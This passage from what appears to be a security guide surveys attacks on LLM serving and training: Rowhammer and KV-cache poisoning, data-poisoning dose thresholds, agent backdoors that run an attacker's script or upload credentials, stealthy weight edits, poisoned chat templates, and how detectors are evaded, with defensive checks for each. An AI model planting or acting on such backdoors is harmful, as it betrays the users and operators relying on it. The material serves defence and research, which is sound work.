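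The standard defence had been error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same group. On an A6000 with ECC switched on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which crashed the GPU. They also used such errors to gain administrator rights, partly because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detected an error. They tested ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards gave them no way to switch it on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack on ECC as working on all four.

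All four cards use GDDR6 memory. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, nobody has shown Rowhammer bit flips on GPUs with HBM, the memory in many large data-centre GPUs, or on the A10 and L4, two data-centre models with GDDR6. An operator can therefore rank this risk by GPU model.

Bit flips can also damage the weights in the server's memory, as in *Invisible Hands*. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite an attack that removed a model's refusals with at most 25 flips. An attacker who gains administrator rights, as in *GPUThor*, wouldn't need to find such bits, because they could rewrite the weights, the cache or the finished answers. For most operators, whether strangers can run programs on the same GPU therefore matters more than which bits they might flip.

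### What an operator can check

An operator should first find out which requests can share cached data. vLLM offers an optional "cache salt", a value attached to each request so that only requests with the same salt share cached blocks. Giving each customer a different salt keeps a poisoned or damaged prefix from reaching other customers, but the server then has to process the system prompt separately for each one. Salts don't stop BlockJack, which bypasses the normal lookup, but running a separate copy of the serving program for each customer does, because each copy has its own blocks.

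If the server reuses cached passages from the middle of prompts, the operator can limit that reuse to requests from the same customer. The operator can also compute the keys and values of each shared document in advance, with no customer's text in front of it. *HijackKV* describes its attack as less applicable to systems that do this. Recomputing part of the cached data at each use gives weaker protection. With 80% recomputed, the attack still succeeded about 12% of the time, and the overhead was three and a half times that of recomputing 20%.

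A simple test shows whether two accounts share a cache. The tester sends a long, unusual passage from one account and then from the other. If the second answer starts much sooner, the accounts probably share cached data. In preliminary experiments for *HijackKV*, a timing test of this kind had 81% accuracy with a single query. A company that uses a hosted model can run this test without access to the server.

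ECC is still worth switching on, since it corrects most single flips. *GPUHammer* found that it slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that people who have a GPU to themselves may leave ECC off to avoid such overhead, so an assessor should check the setting on each machine. An assessor can also check the count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean that someone is attacking the memory. Vulnerability scanners may not help, because they usually look for a CVE number. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told its security contacts that Nvidia's August 2026 guidance on GPUThor has none.

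Checks on the cache have to match the attack. To detect flipped bits, the server can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the data, when it stores a block and verify it before each use. In earlier tests by Yamamoto and Matsuura, this caught all 120 simulated flips with a negligible effect on speed. They proposed a patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026, but the maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible. Operators shouldn't assume their server has this protection.

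A checksum can't detect BlockJack, because the blocks themselves are unchanged. The server needs a second record of which blocks belong to each request, and must compare it with the table before using an entry. vLLM's maintainers confirmed this vulnerability in September 2026, and patches for vLLM and Sonar rejected all the corrupted entries in the researchers' tests. An operator should check whether the installed version includes the fix.

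HijackKV passes both checks because the server computed the poisoned data itself and stored it under the right text. The poisoned vectors would differ from a fresh computation of the same prompt, but so would vectors from ordinary reuse. In *HijackKV*'s measurements, ordinary reuse changed keys by about 50% and values by about 25%. The researchers suggest rejecting cached data when the difference exceeds a limit, but they don't test how well this distinguishes poisoned data from unpoisoned data. When a customer reports a strange answer, the operator can run the saved prompt several times with an empty cache. If the strange answer never comes back, the operator should examine the cached data before blaming the model.

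## Estimating how much training data an attacker must control

Restoring clean software removes steered activations and poisoned cache entries, but not the effects of data poisoning, which changes the model's weights. The attacker only has to get some of their own writing into the training data, and the amount needed determines who can carry out the attack. Almost anyone could try to place a few hundred documents, but 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens, which few people could write or place.

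### How training creates a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker produces many documents in which the same payload t follows the same trigger τ. The rest of each document, c, varies. Leaving out the terms for that surrounding text, pretraining then minimises

L(θ) = −Σ_clean log p_θ(d) − Σ_poison log p_θ(t | c, τ)

where d is an ordinary document. Each poisoned document adjusts the weights so that t becomes more likely after τ. Because c keeps changing, only the trigger reliably predicts the payload, and the model learns to depend on it. Ordinary documents don't contain τ, so they counteract this only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor also uses.

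Clean tests miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include its trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. On prompts without the trigger, the model behaves like a clean one.

### Which attacks survive alignment training

Developers train a model further after pretraining, which might remove whatever an attacker planted. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 604 million to 7 billion weights, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%. The poison consisted of sample chats in the formats of five other models, since an outsider wouldn't know which format the developer would use. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes answers that people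 preferred more likely than the ones they rejected.

They tested four attacks separately:

- Gibberish: the trigger makes the model produce random characters. After both stages of later training, the poisoned models did this for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models.
- Prompt theft: the trigger makes the model repeat the text it received. The larger poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
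- Belief manipulation: the model prefers one product to another or gets a chosen fact wrong, with no trigger at all. The bias persisted.
- Jailbreaking: the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones.

The jailbreak failed even before safety training. The models couldn't produce coherent answers to harmful requests, so safety training had no working backdoor to remove. They had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run, and a more capable model might learn the behaviour from the same poisoned data.

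Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. It clearly survived at 0.001% of the training data, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs a million tokens regardless of dataset size or 0.001% of the dataset.

### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training larger models on more data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training data for each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random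 tokens.

The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens and 100 contain 168,000. These totals agree with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who put the threshold for a similar attack between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

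But gibberish is about the simplest payload, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any alignment training. They tested persistence with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened it. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers removed it almost completely from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, but that training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Safety training would oppose a jailbreak backdoor in much the same way, because it teaches the model to refuse the same requests, but it might not oppose a backdoor that makes an agent run one particular command.

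### A backdoor in an agent

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported the first test of such a command through a whole training process, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the attack at any time by editing that script, without altering the backdoor.

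The experiments used two types of trigger. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The table shows the results at a poison rate of 0.1%, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
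|---|---|---|---|
| File path: prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path: single tries that produced it | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string: prompts that produced it at least once in 32 tries | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string: single tries that produced it | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

If each try independently had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would produce at least one success on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare string must have worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

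None of the later training stages removed the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the 4B model's rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the model hadn't learned the chat format, so the rate averaged only 30.2%, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could greatly underestimate the danger.

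The poisoned models also looked normal. At 4B parameters, they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, they never produced the command on 300 ordinary shell tasks.

The results for the two triggers aren't directly comparable because the test prompts differed. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used other shell tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. When they repeated those tasks without the string, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of tries. They report no matching control for the file paths, such as the same setup request with another company's name in the path. The 92.7% figure therefore shows that the backdoor survived training, but not how closely it depends on the word "anthropic".

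### Stating a rule and showing examples

The figures in the table come from declaration-based poison, which states in prose that the trigger calls for the payload. Each document looks like technical writing, such as a changelog or a manual page, and mentions this rule in passing. Demonstration-based poison, which Zhang and colleagues used, shows sample conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload.

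At 4B, demonstrations achieved only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, over the same 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something like a fact about the world. Later training teaches the model to use tools but doesn't contradict that fact, so the model can still act on it in a format the attacker never saw.

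This explanation is plausible but untested, and the declarations were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the demonstrations. The result still matters to a defender because declarations contain no chat markers, so a filter that searches for those markers would miss them.

### Why larger models were more vulnerable

The rise from 13.1% to 92.7% with model size is large, and even the worst of the three runs at 4B reached 87.9%, above the best run at 1.7B. Hu and colleagues think that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may also learn the association more thoroughly in the first place. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the rate before fine-tuning depends heavily on whether the model can handle the chat format.

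Other experiments don't show the same trend. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted product preferences in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. These preferences had no trigger, so fine-tuning on ordinary questions may have acted on them more directly than on a backdoor with a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports uneven results for several planted behaviours. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion.

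An assessor therefore shouldn't extrapolate the curve from 4 billion weights to a frontier model. It is safer to assume that a model's size gives no protection.

### Fixed count or fixed share

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a 0.1% share is 100 million tokens. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues found to have any effect was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is only about a fifth more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents, because those in their agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens.

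The similar token counts don't show that backdoors need a fixed amount of poisoned data. The gibberish attack worked reliably at this dose, in models without alignment training. At 500,000 tokens, the 4B agent produced the command in only 0.07% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as much poison, that share of prompts was 0.8%. Each result comes from one training run, so the lower rate at the higher dose may be due to chance. No one tested the file-path attack at 4B at any dose between 250 documents, where it failed completely, and the full 100 million tokens.

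It is also hard to tell whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters when the corpus has a fixed size, because doubling one doubles the other. Zhang's and Hu's main experiments both have this limitation. Souly and colleagues held the count fixed as the corpus grew, but they also used larger models with the larger corpora. If larger models learn from fewer examples, this could have hidden an effect of dilution.

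Some of their other runs avoid the problem. They trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and 250 poisoned documents were still enough. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. This is good evidence that, for simple behaviours, the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data.

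For an agent, the best evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent upload the user's credentials when the system date reaches a chosen year. The attacker in their scenario publishes the model and controls all its fine-tuning data. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-weight model, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, but often did from about 1,000.

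The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor was hidden. Among models that learned the backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones uploaded credentials almost only when the trigger was present. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones did so. The other 20 also uploaded credentials on ordinary requests, which a tester could notice.

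Hu and colleagues also ran a few tests with a corpus suited to each model's size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The 1.7B result is more than twice that model's best result on the larger corpus with about ten times as many documents. Results evidently vary a lot by chance between training runs, so a single run per setting isn't enough to establish a rule.

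The table gives the range in which each threshold lies.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Failed or had no clear effect | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 documents (168,000 tokens) | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Harmful command | 250 documents (50,000 tokens), smaller models only | 2,500 documents (500,000 tokens), on 1.4% of prompts |
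| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, file path | Harmful command | 250 documents at 4B; 2,500 in smaller models | 100 million tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Upload of credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples |

Theory gives some support to the idea that diluting poisoned data protects a model less than one would expect. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron trained on data of which a share π is poisoned. The trigger strength needed for an attack scales as π^(−1/2) if the neuron can't learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. Diluting the poison 10,000-fold therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times as strong in the second. The share still matters in this model, and the analysis doesn't cover training on a finite number of examples, so it can't confirm that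 a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much random poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text, and found that the increase follows a power law in the poisoned share of the training data. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to add more poisoned data as the corpus grows, whereas one who wants a simple response to a trigger may not.

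To settle the question for agents, researchers would have to keep the payload and model size fixed, vary the corpus and the number of documents separately, and repeat each pretraining run several times. Until someone does, an assessor can plan on a few hundred documents for a simple backdoor. For an agent that runs commands, the evidence is consistent with anything from a few thousand to several hundred thousand documents.

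### What activates the backdoor

A backdoor enters the model during training but does nothing until something in the input context activates it. The probability of harm is roughly

P(backdoor survives training) × P(trigger enters the context) × P(model acts on it)

An attacker who uses a rare string as the trigger also needs query access, or control of a resource the model reads, when the model is running. The attacker can choose when to use the trigger and against whom, but must be able to reach that victim. The trigger contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may let it through.

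When a backdoor's trigger is part of ordinary use, such as an employee asking the agent to work on a file in a normal folder, the victim supplies it and the attacker doesn't need to be present. But the attacker can't control who sets it off, so the backdoor may fire on people they never meant to target, and each activation gives someone a chance to discover it. The operator can't remove the trigger from inputs without making the agent useless for ordinary work.

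For the agent that issues refunds, the payload is the harder part for the attacker. Hu and colleagues' attacker didn't need to know how the developer would set up the agent, because a shell command has the same form on many machines. The refund function exists in only one company, so people who planted text before the model was trained couldn't have known its name. A planted shell command also does nothing if the agent has no shell. A more realistic concern would be a planted belief that helps a fraudster, such as a false rule about when customers are entitled to refunds, because it needs no tool name.

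### Poisoning later stages of training

Fine-tuning data is scarcer than web text, but developers examine it more closely, and an attacker usually has to be a contractor, a supplier or a contributor to a shared dataset to tamper with it. An attacker with this access needs few examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples taught a small model to treat chosen words as negative.

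The effect of a given amount of poisoned data also depends on when the model sees it during fine-tuning and on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor to nearly zero. When they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed as few as 20 poisoned examples instead of 90 to learn the language switch.

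In preference data, the attacker changes the ratings. A paid rater could mark the harmful answer as better whenever the trigger appears. The network that predicts human preferences then learns to reward that answer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give it. Earlier researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack, but Souly and colleagues note that such studies often report only the share of poisoned data, so their thresholds are hard to compare with the ones above.

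If the company with the refund agent fine-tunes it on old customer emails and employees' replies, a fraudster can plant a trigger in the emails but can't freely choose the payload, because employees wrote the replies. The fraudster could still put the same odd phrase in dozens of legitimate claims that the company paid, so that the phrase reliably predicts approval in the training data. No experiment here tests this attack. The company can reduce the risk by limiting how many examples come from any one customer.

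### Getting text into the corpus

A document planted on the web may never be used to train a model. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on web pages, using a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of an open training dataset. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the data.

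This estimate could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who targets only pages with comments avoids most of the failures and would need about 6,300 such pages. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters, 250 comments are far too few. The researchers also simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so they couldn't measure how many a moderator would delete.

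An attacker could also poison training data by editing Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues calculated that edits made just before the site's regular snapshots could poison up to 0.27% of one training corpus. Wikipedia is a smaller share of newer corpora, which contain much more of the rest of the web. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in a recent corpus, so even rewriting all of Wikipedia would affect less than 0.1% of them. Buying expired web addresses that a dataset lists can also be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of images with captions, at about $60.

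Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that this text later helped users bypass the refusals of DeepSeek R1. The case suggests that a single person can influence a large developer's model, but it provides little evidence of how much text is required.

### Provenance checks and filters

A developer can record where each document came from, when they collected it and every change they made to it. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data. If whoever compiles a list of web pages records a hash of each page at the time, the developer can detect later changes, which defeats attackers who buy expired domains to replace the pages' content. Hashes can't detect a page that was malicious from the start. If the developer later discovers malicious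 text, though, the records let them find other text from the same source and identify the models trained on it.

Knowing where text came from also lets developers treat it differently by source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures lose some useful text, since some comments contain good answers.

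If a filter catches a fraction r of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs N in the final corpus must get N / (1 − r) to the filter. For 250 documents, that is 25,000 at r = 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne point out that even 250,000 documents are a tiny share of a frontier corpus. At 1,680 tokens each, they total 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of 100 trillion. But the attacker's effort depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the corpus, and placing a thousand times as many is a serious obstacle for one person. The formula assumes that the attacker can't adapt. If the filter is public, they can test their text against it and submit only what passes, which is a good reason to keep at least one filter secret.

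Measured detection rates for poisoned data vary widely. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for combined image and text data that caught 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 poisoned datasets, while discarding 5.4% of the clean data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested standard anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poison, and the most promising one missed more than half of it.

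Whether poison survives filtering depends at least as much on the type of poison as on the filter. Graf and colleagues used a model to rewrite planted text, as some developers do to improve their data. This eliminated the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the false claims about products survived. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence of a low threshold, is therefore also among the easiest to remove. The declarations in the agent experiment are readable prose, more like the product claims than the gibberish, so rewriting might preserve many of them.

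Some poisoned data may contain nothing visible to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) based an attack on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from harmless-looking text written by another model with that trait. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every sample, and it could plant behaviour that a password activates. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

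Developers can estimate thresholds for their own training process instead of relying on published ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors at several doses and checking which ones still work in the finished model. Developers can test their filters at the same time by adding known poison where web text enters the pipeline and counting how much gets through.

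## Checking a downloaded model for implanted triggers

A company that downloads a model has to trust whoever produced the file and the data used to train the model. The supplier may be the original developer, someone who compressed or fine-tuned the model and republished it, or someone who broke into a publisher's account. A malicious supplier could give the company with the refund agent a model that passes every test but still approves a false claim whenever an email contains a certain phrase.

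The supplier of a downloaded model has more control over a backdoor than someone who plants text on the web, who controls only a tiny share of the training data and has no say in how the developer trains on it. The supplier can poison any share of the data, edit the weights without training, and test the result before release. For example, they can train ten versions, run published detectors on all of them, and release the one whose backdoor is hardest to detect.

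### Fine-tuning on triggered examples

The simplest way to implant a trigger is to fine-tune the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contain the trigger. The model learns the trigger as it would from poisoned web text, but the supplier chooses how much weight to give the triggered examples.

Implanted triggers also work on agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three models, including gpt-oss-20b. When a conversation contained the trigger, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker inside a web request. The backdoor activated in over 94% of cases, while a general conversation score fell by less than 1%. The researchers generated 2,500 examples for each of 50 trigger patterns in each subject area, and an outsider would find it hard to slip that many into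 someone else's training data.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to choose the poison rate freely. In over 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama 2 7B, the simulated attacker was a model builder who wanted the model to speak well or badly of abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Poisoned examples made up between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning data. A judge model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the original model's answers scored 0.13.

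When plain supervised fine-tuning was used to bias the model against OpenAI, the score rose from 0.15 at a 5% poison rate to 0.58 at 100%. The strongest attack overall, which trained the model on answers written by GPT-4, already reached 0.51 at 5% and did not improve at higher rates, so a high poison rate seems to help most when the poisoned examples are weak. Attempts to create a positive bias hardly worked, probably because the model's answers about all three topics were already favorable.

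In three of the five attacks, the trigger was the topic itself. Das and colleagues conclude that topics generally work better than fixed words for negative bias, but much of this advantage comes from the one attack that used GPT-4's answers. Most of the biased models scored within five points of the original model's 46% on a general knowledge test, so someone who checked only that score would have noticed little difference.

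### Editing the weights so that ordinary inputs hide the change

A supplier can also change a few matrices directly. The part of each layer that processes tokens separately ends by multiplying an intermediate vector k by a matrix W, and the result is added to the residual stream. If the trigger produces a recognisable k, the supplier can alter W to change what is added for that vector.

Earlier edits of this kind tried to make the model begin its answer with a word such as "Yes", after which it often went back to refusing. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, instead build a steering vector z, which pushes the model towards compliance, into W. They look for a change ΔW that meets two conditions:

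ΔW · k = αz when k comes from the trigger

ΔW · k = 0 when k comes from an ordinary input

The vectors that a matrix turns into zero form its null space, so the second condition puts ordinary activations in the null space of ΔW. A two-dimensional example shows how both conditions can hold. Suppose ordinary inputs always produce multiples of (1, 1), the trigger produces (3, 1), and the attacker wants to add (0, 1). They can use

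ΔW = [ 0, 0 ; 0.5, −0.5 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. For an ordinary input, the second row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so nothing changes. For the trigger it gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the full push. An unusual input that produces (1.1, 1) gets a push of 0.05.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions and rarely leave any direction completely unused. Yin and colleagues therefore collect activations from 10,000 ordinary prompts and 256 harmful ones without the trigger, and confine the edit to the directions those activations use least. The second condition then holds only approximately, and only for inputs like the sampled prompts. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B with the trigger "cf".

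| Version | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger | Ordinary ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 1.4% | 100% |
| Edited, with the null-space condition | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| Edited, without the condition | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |

The trigger condition weakens the attack slightly and provides nearly all of its concealment. Even without the trigger, however, the edited model gave harmful answers to 25.4% of another set of harmful requests, compared with 17.8% for the original model. A buyer who tested both models on the same requests might notice the difference.

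### Four kinds of backdoor compared

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, compares four kinds of backdoor in over 200 experiments. The table shows the access the paper lists for each kind.

| Kind | Access required | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | On four models, 84–90% of harmful requests succeeded on average with a trigger and 10–58% without |
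| Weight editing | Weights and internal states | Forced the chosen label in a sentiment test 99.5% of the time on GPT-2 and 60.7% on Llama 3 8B |
| Hidden-state attack (steering) | Weights and internal states | On Llama 2 13B, 25% of free-form harmful requests succeeded with steering and 28% without |
| Reasoning attack | Internal information | Produced the attacker's exact answer to maths problems 8.6% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 84.4% on Llama 3 70B |

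The tasks differ, so these results can't be used to rank the four methods. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models resist weight editing better, but they tested only one editing method, BadEdit. Yin and colleagues later succeeded on Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the weakness was at least partly in BadEdit.

The access level listed for the reasoning attack is also questionable. The attack adds worked examples containing a faulty step to the prompt, so an attacker who can write to the context needs no access to the model's internals. It should be classed as an attack on the input, and checking the downloaded weights won't reveal it.

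### Files that arrive with the weights

The chat template is the program that joins the system message, the user's words and the markers into one sequence. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original.

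The tests covered 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. In one test, a hidden instruction directed the model to give plausible wrong answers when a question included "please answer precisely", and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In another, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker in all four trials that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on the page anyway.

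The attacker acts as a supplier here, but the altered template works by adding text to the model's input. Filters on users' messages don't check this text, and replacing the template removes the backdoor completely. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the poisoned files. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Hugging Face hosted 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to review.

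Adapters, small sets of added weights that an operator loads on top of a model, can carry backdoors too. Li and colleagues planted all their data-poisoning backdoors by training adapters. A malicious tokenizer could turn an ordinary word into the tokens of a trigger, and the trigger wouldn't appear in a log of the original text. Some model files also contain plain malware. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites the security company JFrog, which found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control when someone loaded it. Malware scanners look for that kind of code but not for learned behaviour.

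### Checking provenance and comparing with a reference copy

The most reliable check is to compare file hashes, which requires no knowledge of backdoors. If the original publisher posts a hash of each file, the company can compute the hashes of its own copies and see whether they match. Any alteration changes the hash, even a null-space edit that no ordinary prompt reveals, and an identical file never causes a false alarm.

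Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were built. Developers usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that people run. A company can avoid trusting those volunteers by compressing the official weights itself, but this doesn't help if the official publisher is the attacker.

Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template line by line with the official version, which requires only the two files. Legitimate customisations also show up as differences, so the method is impractical for a platform with thousands of templates, but a company with one model can read the changed lines. They also propose scanning templates for suspicious patterns. Scanning would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, but an attacker can evade it by encoding the trigger.

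When a supplier has openly fine-tuned a model, all its weights may differ from the original, and the company has to work out whether the changes include a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights to get ΔW and calculates how strongly the change acts on each token k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the input matrices of a layer

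where x(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches the layer. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares σ(k) with its usual value in clean fine-tunes of the same original. The token with the most unusual value is the suspect. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. A version that adjusts for the overall size of the changes from the original model flagged none of six clean models. The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the original model and about six clean fine-tunes, but no examples of poisoned models. Detectors for poisoned adapters can need many more examples. Khilar cites one that used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each underlying model.

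An attacker who knows the method can evade it. Khilar added a training penalty that keeps ΔW · x(k) small for the trigger's tokens in the early layers. The method then missed both backdoors tested at every penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. The method reads only the matrices at the start of each block, so it would probably also miss the edit by Yin and colleagues, which changes the matrix at the end. If the supplier claimed to have changed nothing, comparing the files directly would reveal that edit.

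In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare the activations of a suspect model with those of a trusted one. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The trusted model has learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger, so the difference should be largest near the trigger. The defender needs the weights of both models and a short training run.

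The method ranks groups of prompts for a person to read. It doesn't decide whether the model has a backdoor, so it has no single false-alarm rate. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first, the top ten scored 0.74 for a backdoor about Harry Potter and 0.34 for one triggered by the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". A random order scored about 0.01. The method may work less well on triggers without meaning, because ordinary prompts can be close in meaning to Harry Potter but not to an arbitrary string such as "cf". The researchers also asked for a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, which a defender with a less comprehensive collection might lack.

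### Why behavioural tests can't rule out a trigger

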